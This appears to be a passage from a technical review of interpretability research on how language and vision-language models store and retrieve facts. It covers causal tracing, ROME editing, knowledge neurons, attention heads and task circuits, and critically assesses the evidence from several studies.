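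At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. To test whether the MLP blocks were necessary, the researchers restored the residual stream at that token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not cause a similar loss. The information from the lowest layers apparently becomes useful only after it passes through the middle MLP blocks.

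Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recognize the subject at its last token and add learned information about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also suggested that this account was complete and that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

### Editing a fact

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), was meant to test this hypothesis. An MLP block contains two matrices. The first produces a pattern of neuron activity, and the second, W, turns that pattern into the block's output. ROME treats the pattern as a key and the output as the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works in three steps:

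1. Record the neuron pattern at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different random openings. This is the key, k.
2. Search for an output vector, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k now produces v, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

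Here C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector proportional to the difference between the desired output v and the current output Wk.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own dataset of false statements. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone, it gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they varied the edit's location, it worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

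### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

The tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also agreed for individual facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is large.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. Editors usually change GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at once and calculated the share of the lost probability that came back:

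tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(noise)) / (P(clean) − P(noise))

Each P is the probability of the true object. For one Space Needle prompt, it was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, so restoring activations that raised it to 0.462 would give a tracing effect of 0.5. The researchers took the largest effect at any token as the layer's score. They then used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers, and measured success as the share of the possible increase in that object's probability:

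rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One might object that there was little variation for tracing to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the failure at the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success and three other editing methods. They also tried five editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing does:

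| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make a false object more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true object less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true object more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise on the subject | Make the true object more likely |

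Across these problems and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2%, even though much of the variation remained. The relationship was strongest for fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing, but it was still too weak to help choose a layer.

### Is tracing wrong, or does it answer another question?

These results could mean that tracing fails to find where the model stores facts, but Hase and colleagues prefer the explanation that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer during one run, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough contribution from one layer could outweigh what the others add. "Many layers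 could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They regard this as a hypothesis and find it surprising, since rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Tracing correctly identified the subject's last token as the place to edit, at least on average, and the experiment that held MLP outputs at their corrupted values supports the MLPs' role without relying on editing. The results of Hase and colleagues don't contradict either finding, but they remove the support that ROME seemed to give to the claim about layers, because an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little. Meng and colleagues partly anticipated this by suggesting that any middle layer could hold any fact, but ROME also worked well outside the middle layers.

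### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

An edit that changes the answer to a prompt may not change the fact as a person would understand it. Niu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), both for ROME and for Dai and colleagues' earlier proposal that two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLP blocks can express a fact.

The researchers first applied the search for knowledge neurons to a rule of grammar. They looked for neurons that affect whether the language model BERT predicts a singular determiner ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those") before a noun. They tested 283 pairs of determiner and noun, each in 1,000 sentences. The same neuron turned up for every pair with "these" or "those", and another turned up for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". By their measures, these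 neurons were about as localized as the ones for facts and were in the same upper layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", so the finding extended beyond the words used to obtain it. But the change also made "scattered" less likely, a word that appears more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule.

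Suppressing the neurons also had a limited effect on the model's choices, reversing at most 5.2% of its grammatical preferences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. As with the MLP blocks that appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks, finding a neuron by searching for facts doesn't show that its function is to store them.

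ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt 96–100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, but did much worse on two tests of whether the change carried over. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another, it gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

The second failure is weaker evidence against the storage account. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in only one direction, and even unedited models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The toothache example is more troubling for the account because the two phrases mean the same thing, but ROME finds a fact by the neuron pattern at the subject's last token, and a different phrase may produce a different pattern. Both failures suggest that ROME edits a link from a particular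 wording of the subject to an answer, which is narrower than a fact.

Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on grammatical prompts and found no clear separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site. Many individual facts didn't show the separation either. The two sites therefore describe the average over many facts better than they describe each fact.

### What noise on the subject leaves out

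The choice of corrupted input determines which components patching can find. Adding noise only to the subject seriously restricts the search because it leaves the relation intact. Any component that responds only to the relation therefore works normally in the corrupted run, and restoring it changes nothing.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added the noise to the relation instead. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an MLP or attention output at the last token of the relation had an average effect of 2.23%, compared with at most 0.06% anywhere else, including the subject. This position also had the largest effect in GPT-J (3.15%) and Llama-2 7B (only 0.06%). Some effect is unsurprising there because the last relation token is also the end of the prompt. The more informative result is that MLP blocks from the early to the middle-late layers contributed at this position, where the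 original account gave attention the main role.

This helps explain a side effect of ROME. After an edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a citizen of Britain, a model may also give a British answer when asked about his wife. ROME makes its change at the subject, which in many prompts the model processes before the relation. Liu and colleagues edited at the last relation token instead, and improved on earlier methods by over 30% on a test of whether other facts about the subject stayed the same.

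Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how the subject and the relation combine. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it directly raised the logit of each possible answer, and how much of that came from attending to the subject or to the relation. They found four kinds of contribution at the end of the prompt:

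- **Subject heads** attend to the subject and raise words associated with it, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises "basketball".
- **Relation heads** attend to the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as the names of countries, whatever the subject.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and make both kinds of contribution.
- **MLP blocks** also raise many answers of the right type, without favoring the correct one.

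The right answer gets the highest logit because both kinds of contribution raise it. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then gains 4 and the others gain 2, although neither group of heads alone would have put "Italy" ahead of all the others.

Chughtai and colleagues accept that early MLP blocks gather information about the subject at its last token. Their results change the second half of the account, in which attention only has to copy the answer to the end of the prompt. They see a similar gap in the IOI study, which explains only how the model chooses between names.

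Their evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

Later work supports the general picture. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured when the relation and the subject each start to control the prediction at the final token. The relation did so first in four architectures and eight families of prompts, some of them about word forms or symbols instead of facts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts whose answer depends on the year. In four models, the year affected the answer by two routes. It changed the information at the subject's last token. The final position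 also attended to the year directly, and MLP blocks there turned it into a preference for the right answer. The effects of the two routes were additive, and most questions used both. The subject's last token therefore still matters for these facts, but tracing it alone would miss part of the computation.

### Differences between relations

An average over many relations can also hide differences between them. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to identify which relation a sentence expresses. The probes used activations from just before the model produced the object. The four models, three from Llama 3 and one from Qwen3, had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

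Probes on the outputs of individual attention heads worked best, picking the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time in every model. When the probes could use only what the heads had taken from the last token of the first entity, usually the subject, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other parts of the prompt, as expected from the work on relation heads.

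Results varied widely across the 16 relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 99.24% for "constellation" but only 39.76% for "part of". Probes did better on relations with few possible objects and on those whose signal was concentrated in a few heads. They did worse when the same two entities were often linked by several relations.

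Popovič and Färber stress that these are correlations and describe the probes. A model might recall "part of" facts well in a form that a linear probe can't read. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with examples such as capitals and sports, which have a limited set of answers, because the mechanisms found on them may look tidier than those behind factual recall in general.

### Differences between model families

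Most of the early evidence came from GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing experiments in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each model. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as in the earlier work. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects.

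A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues held one type of output at its corrupted value, in the layer where its effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

| Model | Loss when holding MLP | Loss when holding attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
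| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

By this measure, the MLP blocks matter most in all four models, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can take another path when one layer is blocked. They therefore ran a third test, setting attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero over five consecutive layers and counting how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this number in the Qwen models, so they concluded that these models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

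That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Setting five layers of attention to zero is a drastic change, and it also stops the last token of a name from receiving information about the earlier ones. A model could need attention to recognize the subject and still use MLP blocks to recall facts about it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to ROME, suggested this for GPT-J, where early attention also had a strong effect but holding it at its corrupted value made little difference. When Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, early attention remained important in Qwen, so combining the parts of a name can't fully explain the restoration result. But they didn't report the zeroing test for these subjects.

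Some models also differed from others in their family. GPT-2 Large showed a clear contribution from early attention, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B, blocking early attention did the most damage. MLP size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not explain the pattern. The importance of early MLP blocks at the subject's last token does carry over, since holding them at their corrupted values caused a large loss in every family. But the original finding that attention contributes little at that position does not hold for Qwen. Choe and colleagues recommend that editors of Qwen models target attention, but they didn't test such edits, and tracing has predicted poorly where edits work.

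The two sites also appear in models that don't generate text from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in MLP blocks, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention. The peak at the early site was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts they predicted with similar confidence, so recall seems more spread out in them.

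### One fact, several ways to ask

A model that has stored a fact may still fail to produce it when the wording of the question changes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two problems by teaching models fictional facts. Most of their detailed experiments used Pythia-410M and invented countries and capitals:

1. One copy of the model learned 1,000 facts as statements only ("The capital of A is B."). Another learned the same facts in five forms, including questions and short entries such as "Capital of A: B."
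2. Both copies then learned 1,000 new facts, as statements only.
3. The researchers tested the new facts in forms that neither copy had seen in training, such as the list entry "- Capital of X:".

Both copies completed the statements almost perfectly (99.5% and 99.7%). On the list entries, the copy trained only on statements scored 0%, while the other scored 97.7%. Since both received the same training on the new facts, the copy that scored 0% must have learned the facts without learning to retrieve them from a list entry.

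Jang and colleagues then looked at the vector just before the answer, which they call the context state. They ran the failing list prompt but replaced its context state at layer 4 with one from a different prompt:

| Source of the context state | Accuracy on the list prompt |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.000 |
| Statement about the same fact | 0.963 |
| Statement about another capital | 0.951 |
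| Statement about a currency | 0.946 |
| Statement about a population | 0.928 |

The context state can't be supplying the answer, because a state from a prompt about another country's currency works almost as well. It seems to enable the model to retrieve whatever fact answers the prompt. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect, which suggests that the information there was already adequate. These results fit the original division between information stored at the subject and a later step that reads it out, and they show that different facts and relations can share the later step.

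Part of the effect comes from how the prompts end. The statement ends in "is" and the list entry ends in a colon, and changing the colon to "is" raised accuracy to 0.948 without any intervention. At layer 4, a context state from a prompt with no country gave an accuracy of 0.734, so most of the effect there came from the final word. By layer 6, such a state gave only 0.02, while states from prompts that named a country gave 0.70 to 0.78. By then the model had combined the final word with something about the request, but not with the particular fact.

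Jang and colleagues found related effects in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the Qwen model already answered 60.3% of list prompts correctly without help. They caution that facts learned from ordinary text may involve other mechanisms. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) supports this caution. It reports that, for facts learned in ordinary pretraining, different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. The two results may be compatible. The fictional facts appeared in only one form, so training did little to make the model store them more than once, whereas a well-known fact appears in training text in many forms. Swapping context states between tasks for well-known facts would help show whether a model stores each fact once and reads it in several ways, or stores it more than once.

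## Image captioning and other visual tasks

In a vision-language model, an image encoder divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. An adapter converts these vectors into a form that a language model can process together with the words of the prompt. Because the language model is an ordinary transformer, researchers can use activation patching and ablation on its components as they would with text. They can then check whether a component that matters for one visual task also matters for another, or for the same task posed in words, such as a question that names the Space Needle instead of showing a photograph of it.

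*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing from text models to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP got 80% of color questions right, but only 26% of location questions and 3% of counting questions, partly because it phrased its answers differently from the dataset (for example, "2" instead of "two"). Palit and colleagues traced only the color questions because they wanted to study something the model did well. They added noise to the image and restored one activation at a time. Over 200 questions, restoring helped mainly in the last layer of the part that reads the question and the last three layers of the part that produces the answer. These layers may matter whenever BLIP uses an image, or only when it names colors.

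### Neurons that turn images into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that combines GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. A single linear layer connects them, which other researchers had trained on captioning while leaving GPT-J unchanged. Given 196 image patches followed by "A picture of", GPT-J writes a caption. Any GPT-J neuron that helps to caption a picture is therefore processing a kind of input that it never received in training.

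GPT-J, rather than the linear layer, seems to translate the image patches into words. Schwettmann and colleagues found the words closest to the layer's outputs, and these matched the images no better than the words closest to random vectors (19.17 against 19.22 on CLIPScore, a measure of how well a text fits an image).

To find the neurons responsible, they gave each neuron an attribution score for the first noun in the caption:

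score = Z × ∂y/∂Z

Here Z is the neuron's input at one image patch, before the activation function, and y is the logit of the noun. The second factor is how fast y changes with Z. The product is the neuron's score, and it roughly estimates how much the noun's logit would fall if the neuron were absent. One backward pass through the model gives the scores of all neurons.

Schwettmann and colleagues also identified the words each neuron promotes by converting its output weights into scores over the vocabulary. One neuron in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons promote mostly recognizable words, and the rest promote word fragments or punctuation.

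They then ablated neurons in order of their scores on images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Removing up to 6,400 of the top neurons, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely affected it.

This is strong evidence that the score finds neurons that matter for a particular caption. It isn't evidence for a fixed set of captioning neurons, because the scores depend on the image and the ablation tested each ranking on the image that produced it. A separate experiment tests that better. For each of ten categories of image, the researchers took the 20 neurons that most often scored highly on 200 images. On new images, these neurons were more active for their own category than for the others. Their activity also tended to coincide with the object, and across 12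 categories, the image patches where they were most active outlined it better than those of random neurons did.

All of these tests used one model and one task, captioning. They don't show whether the same neurons would help the model answer a question about the picture, or whether another vision-language model has similar neurons. They also show which words a neuron promotes, but not what activates it in ordinary text. The horse neuron promotes the same words whenever it is active, since its output weights don't change, but something other than horses might activate it in text. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a coherent list of output words doesn't show that this one responds only to horses.

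### Four tasks on the same images

Three years later, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared the neurons behind four tasks: answering questions, reading text in the image, writing captions, and retrieval, in which the model has to pick the right caption from 50 candidates. They used 12,000 COCO images and posed all four tasks on every image, so only the instructions differed. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each model and task, they proceeded as follows:

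1. Replace the output of each attention head with the average of the other heads in its layer, and keep the 30 heads (25 in Qwen) whose replacement does the most harm.
2. Measure how much each neuron directly promotes the words of the correct answer, and how much of this contribution disappears when those heads are disrupted.
3. Keep the 1% of neurons with the largest losses.

On held-out images, masking these neurons lowered LLaVA's score by 27.3% on question answering, 19.0% on text reading, 19.8% on captioning and 7.4% on retrieval. Qwen's scores on these tasks fell by 36.5%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 5.4%, respectively. Masking a random 1% of neurons lowered scores by at most 3.3% on any task.

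The researchers then grouped the neurons by which tasks' lists they appeared on. Most appeared on only one list, and the groups shared by two or more tasks were much smaller. The next table gives the percentage drop in each task's score when the researchers masked one group, with LLaVA first and Qwen second. The random group has as many neurons as the most damaging shared group.

| Task | Neurons for this task only | Most damaging shared group | Neurons for all four tasks | Random neurons |
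|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5.9 / 14.8 | 10.7 / 26.0 (shared with retrieval) | 1.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 1.3 |
| Text reading | 6.5 / 9.2 | 9.8 / 12.5 (shared with question answering) | 0.2 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 1.7 |
| Captioning | 6.2 / 7.4 | 14.3 / 16.1 (shared with question answering and text reading) | 3.9 / 5.3 | −1.1 / 2.3 |
| Retrieval | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.3 / 3.4 (shared with question answering) | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.4 |

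Wang, Hu and Jiang conclude that shared neurons matter more than task-specific ones, and that question answering acts as a hub because its neurons are in all of the most damaging groups. The first conclusion is too broad. Each task belongs to seven shared groups, and the table shows only the most damaging of these. In both models and on all four tasks, the task-specific neurons did more damage than any of the other six shared groups. It would be more accurate to say that each task depends heavily on one small shared group and less on a large group of its own.

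A neuron identified as important for two tasks can also matter much more to one than to the other. In LLaVA, masking the neurons shared by question answering and text reading lowered performance by 9.8% on text reading but only 1.3% on question answering. Masking the neurons shared by captioning, question answering and text reading lowered performance by 14.3% on captioning, and by 1.4% and 3.1% on the other two tasks. The pattern was the same in Qwen. The number of shared neurons therefore overstates how much the tasks depend on the same neurons, much as overlap between circuits did for text tasks.

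The task-specific groups, by contrast, mostly affect their own tasks. Masking one of them never reduced performance on another task by more than 2.4%, and sometimes improved it slightly. The exception is the retrieval group in Qwen, where masking reduced performance slightly more on question answering (2.0%) than on retrieval (1.8%), though both losses were small. This agrees with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits made of neurons are much more specific than circuits made of heads and MLP blocks.

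The captioning result turned out to depend on the choice of images. Every image had to contain writing, because one of the tasks was to read it. Wang, Hu and Jiang suspected that this explained why captioning shared so much with text reading, so they painted over the writing and masked the same groups again:

| Neurons masked | LLaVA, writing visible | LLaVA, writing covered | Qwen, writing visible | Qwen, writing covered |
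|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by captioning, question answering and text reading | 14.3 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| Shared by captioning and question answering only | 5.0 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 13.3 |

These figures are also percentages of the captioning score lost. The instruction, photographs and neuron groups were the same as before, but a different group mattered most. A researcher who had studied captioning only on these images would have concluded that it relies on neurons for reading text, which is wrong for most photographs. Changing the prompt altered the result as much as changing the task might have.

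The evidence from other datasets is weaker. The paper reports the same masking experiment on three of them, but its largest figure for each task matches, to two decimal places, Qwen's loss on the COCO images when the researchers masked its whole top 1%, which looks like an error in the table. In a more usable experiment, Wang, Hu and Jiang used COCO images to learn a multiplier for each neuron in a task's most damaging shared group, then applied the multipliers unchanged to the new datasets. The average score across tasks rose from 0.510 to 0.515 in LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 in Qwen. When they relearned the multipliers on a fifth of the new data, the scores reached 0.526 and 0.579, while adjusting random neurons made no difference. The neurons therefore seem to keep some of their importance on new images, but the gains are small.

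### Removing the heads that attend to the image

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) compared captioning with question answering by suppressing the attention heads in PaliGemma-3B that attend most to image patches. Another model, Gemma-3-12b-it, judged whether the outputs were correct.

| Heads removed | Captions judged correct | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
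| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

At face value, the heads matter for captioning but not for answering questions. They would then be a clear example of a component that looks general, because it attends to the image whatever the task, but matters for only one task.

The numbers can't support that much. The study used 100 to 200 images for most of its experiments and doesn't give a separate figure for this one. With 100 images, the difference between two of these percentages would have a standard error of about 6 points, and with 200 images about 4 points. The fall in captioning from 83% to 66% is probably real on either assumption. The falls to 81% and 78% could easily be noise, as could the rise in question answering to 72%. More importantly, a real fall of several points in question answering could have gone unnoticed. The contrast between the two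 tasks amounts to about two standard errors with 100 images and less than three with 200. (These are rough estimates, and using the same images in every trial would make the comparisons somewhat more precise.)

The study also has problems that more images wouldn't solve. Shanbhag and colleagues report no trial with random heads, so losing any 20 heads might have hurt captioning as much. Their standard question was "How many objects are in the image?", which has no definite answer for most photographs, and a judge may accept a plausible guess. The researchers noticed more answers that sounded plausible but didn't fit the image, which suggests that the model used the image less well even though its accuracy didn't fall. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of heads tested, since the methods list trials with 5, 20 and 50 heads but the results give accuracies for 5, 10 and 20.

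Ranking heads by attention is another weakness, because a head can attend to the image without affecting the answer. Wang, Hu and Jiang instead ranked heads by how much replacing them hurt performance, and found heads that question answering depended on, though in other models. For now, the PaliGemma result is mainly a reason to repeat that ranking on PaliGemma, with a random control and questions that have definite answers, which would show whether the two tasks really differ.

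### The same task in words and in pictures

All the comparisons so far keep the image and change the task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, did the reverse. They wrote five tasks that a model can do from either a text or an image:

- **Counting:** say how many objects of one kind are in a list or a picture.
- **Arithmetic:** solve a problem such as 56 + 14, either typed or shown as an image.
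- **Spatial ordering:** give the color of an object from its position in a scene.
- **Factual recall:** give a fact about a person or landmark from a name or a photograph.
- **Sentiment:** say whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, from a caption or a picture.

They found a circuit for each version in three models, Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The components were attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. They estimated every component's effect from gradients and kept the smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.8. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens.

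Each prompt has three parts, so Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit in three as well. In the counting task, the data is the list or picture of objects. The query is the question, such as "How many bananas are there?", whose wording is nearly the same in both versions. Generation happens at the last token, where the model produces its answer. They measured the overlap between the text and image circuits for each part, and corrected it for the overlap that random circuits of the same sizes would have:

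corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. To test whether the remaining components had different functions, Nikankin and colleagues swapped one part of the circuits at a time. For example, they replaced the query components of the text circuit for counting with those of the image circuit. They ran this hybrid on text prompts with everything else ablated and measured its faithfulness. They also made the reverse swap, tested it on image prompts, and averaged the two scores. For comparison, they swapped in the same number of random components.

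| Part of the circuit | Corrected overlap | Faithfulness after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0 | No better than with random components |
| Query | 12% | Close to the original circuit |
| Generation | 38% | Close to the original circuit |

The query result is the most interesting. When the researchers replaced the text circuit's query components, which process the question, with those of the image circuit, the hybrid circuit worked almost as well as the original, although few of the replacements belong to the text circuit. The image circuit's query components can therefore take the output of the text circuit's data components, do what the task requires, and pass on a result that the text circuit's generation components can use. If they did something specific to images, they would be no more useful in a text prompt than random components, and faithfulness would have fallen, as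 it did when the researchers exchanged the data components. So the model appears to contain two largely different sets of components that can do the same work, one of which ranks higher for text and the other for images.

This resembles the copying circuits for rare and common words, which also looked different but worked on each other's prompts. But Zheng and Shi found that sets of heads with little in common could owe most of their effect to the few heads they shared. The same could be true here, since the exchanged query components include the 12% that the two circuits share, and the random ones don't. Keeping only the shared components would test this. Researchers could also measure how much two circuits for the same version of a task overlap when they are found on different prompts. If the overlap were well below 100%, part of the apparent difference between text and images would come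 from the search method.

The data components, by contrast, failed both tests. Nikankin and colleagues couldn't match individual words to image patches, so for these components they ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons each circuit used. The overlap was still close to zero, even in Gemma-3, whose language model learned from images and text together from the start. The separation therefore isn't just a result of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model.

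This finding is compatible with the horse neuron, which was trained on text and then worked on images. Schwettmann and colleagues showed that a neuron can respond to image patches and promote suitable words, but not that GPT-J uses the same neuron when it reads the word "horse". If GPT-J is like the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, it probably uses different neurons for the word. Running the exchange on GPT-J with its linear layer would test this directly.

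### Using the difference to improve the models

Nikankin and colleagues wanted to explain why models usually do better on the text version of a task than on the image version. The exchange suggested that the difference arises in the data part of the prompt, so they compared the activations at image patches with those at the words of the matching text. They found that the two become more similar in later layers. By then, the model has already moved most of the information from the data to later parts of the prompt, so the similarity comes too late to help much.

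They therefore ran each image prompt twice. On the first run, they saved a later layer's activations at the image patches, and on the second, they inserted these into an earlier layer. Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between image and text prompts. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen to 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral.

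The improvement supports the paper's account, though not decisively. The paper reports the best result from many pairs of layers, and choosing the best would yield some improvement even if the account were wrong. Doing the same with text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases, which is evidence against the idea that any extra processing would produce the improvement. But text accuracy was higher to begin with, so it had less room to rise.

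### Heads that serve several datasets

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for heads that do one job across many visual questions. They broke 1,409 questions from existing benchmarks into 5,744 smaller ones and labeled each smaller question with one of eight functions, such as recognizing objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic. They then trained linear probes on the output of every head in six models to predict which function a question required. For each function, they treated the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes as that function's heads.

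Suppressing these heads generally did much more harm than suppressing random ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, arithmetic accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 66% after suppressing the same number of random heads. Suppressing a function's own heads also hurt that function more than suppressing another function's heads.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads served more than one function, but whether that is more than chance depends on the cutoff used to select them. If the selected heads are the top 10% for each function, random selection would assign about a third of them to more than one function, so the overlap is smaller than expected by chance. Elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues use a stricter cutoff, and fewer than 7% of the heads reach its required probe accuracy of above 0.9. With that cutoff, 18% would be far more than expected by chance.

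Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the heads matter on benchmarks, using 200 questions from each. Suppressing the arithmetic heads lowered accuracy on Clevr-Math, a set of counting and arithmetic problems about pictures, from 94% to 0% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 93% to 13% in InternVL3-8B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell only from 70% to 59%, and the other three models, which started at 20% or less, didn't get meaningfully worse. Suppressing the object-recognition heads lowered accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but changed it by no more than 3 points in the other five models. They describe a significant drop in all models, which these figures don't support. Both benchmarks also supplied questions for the dataset used to find the heads, so neither tests the heads on unfamiliar material.

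Cross-dataset ablations provide better evidence of reuse. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT-7B on six image classification datasets. For each dataset, they ranked heads by how well they could reconstruct each head's outputs at the image patches from the vectors that the model uses to produce the class names. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs, which is harsher than removing them. Reversing the top 32 heads for a dataset severely reduced accuracy on all six, while reversing random heads from the same layers did much less harm.

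When Basile and colleagues intervened on the top 16 heads from one dataset while testing the model on another, performance suffered more if the datasets had similar subject matter. Two datasets of digits, one handwritten and one photographed from house numbers, shared many heads, and intervening on either dataset's heads hurt performance on the other. The same was true of two datasets of aerial and satellite images. Intervening on the digit heads also hurt recognition of traffic signs, which look nothing like handwriting but often contain numbers. These heads therefore matter beyond the dataset used to find them, and Basile and colleagues saw similar trends in three other models.

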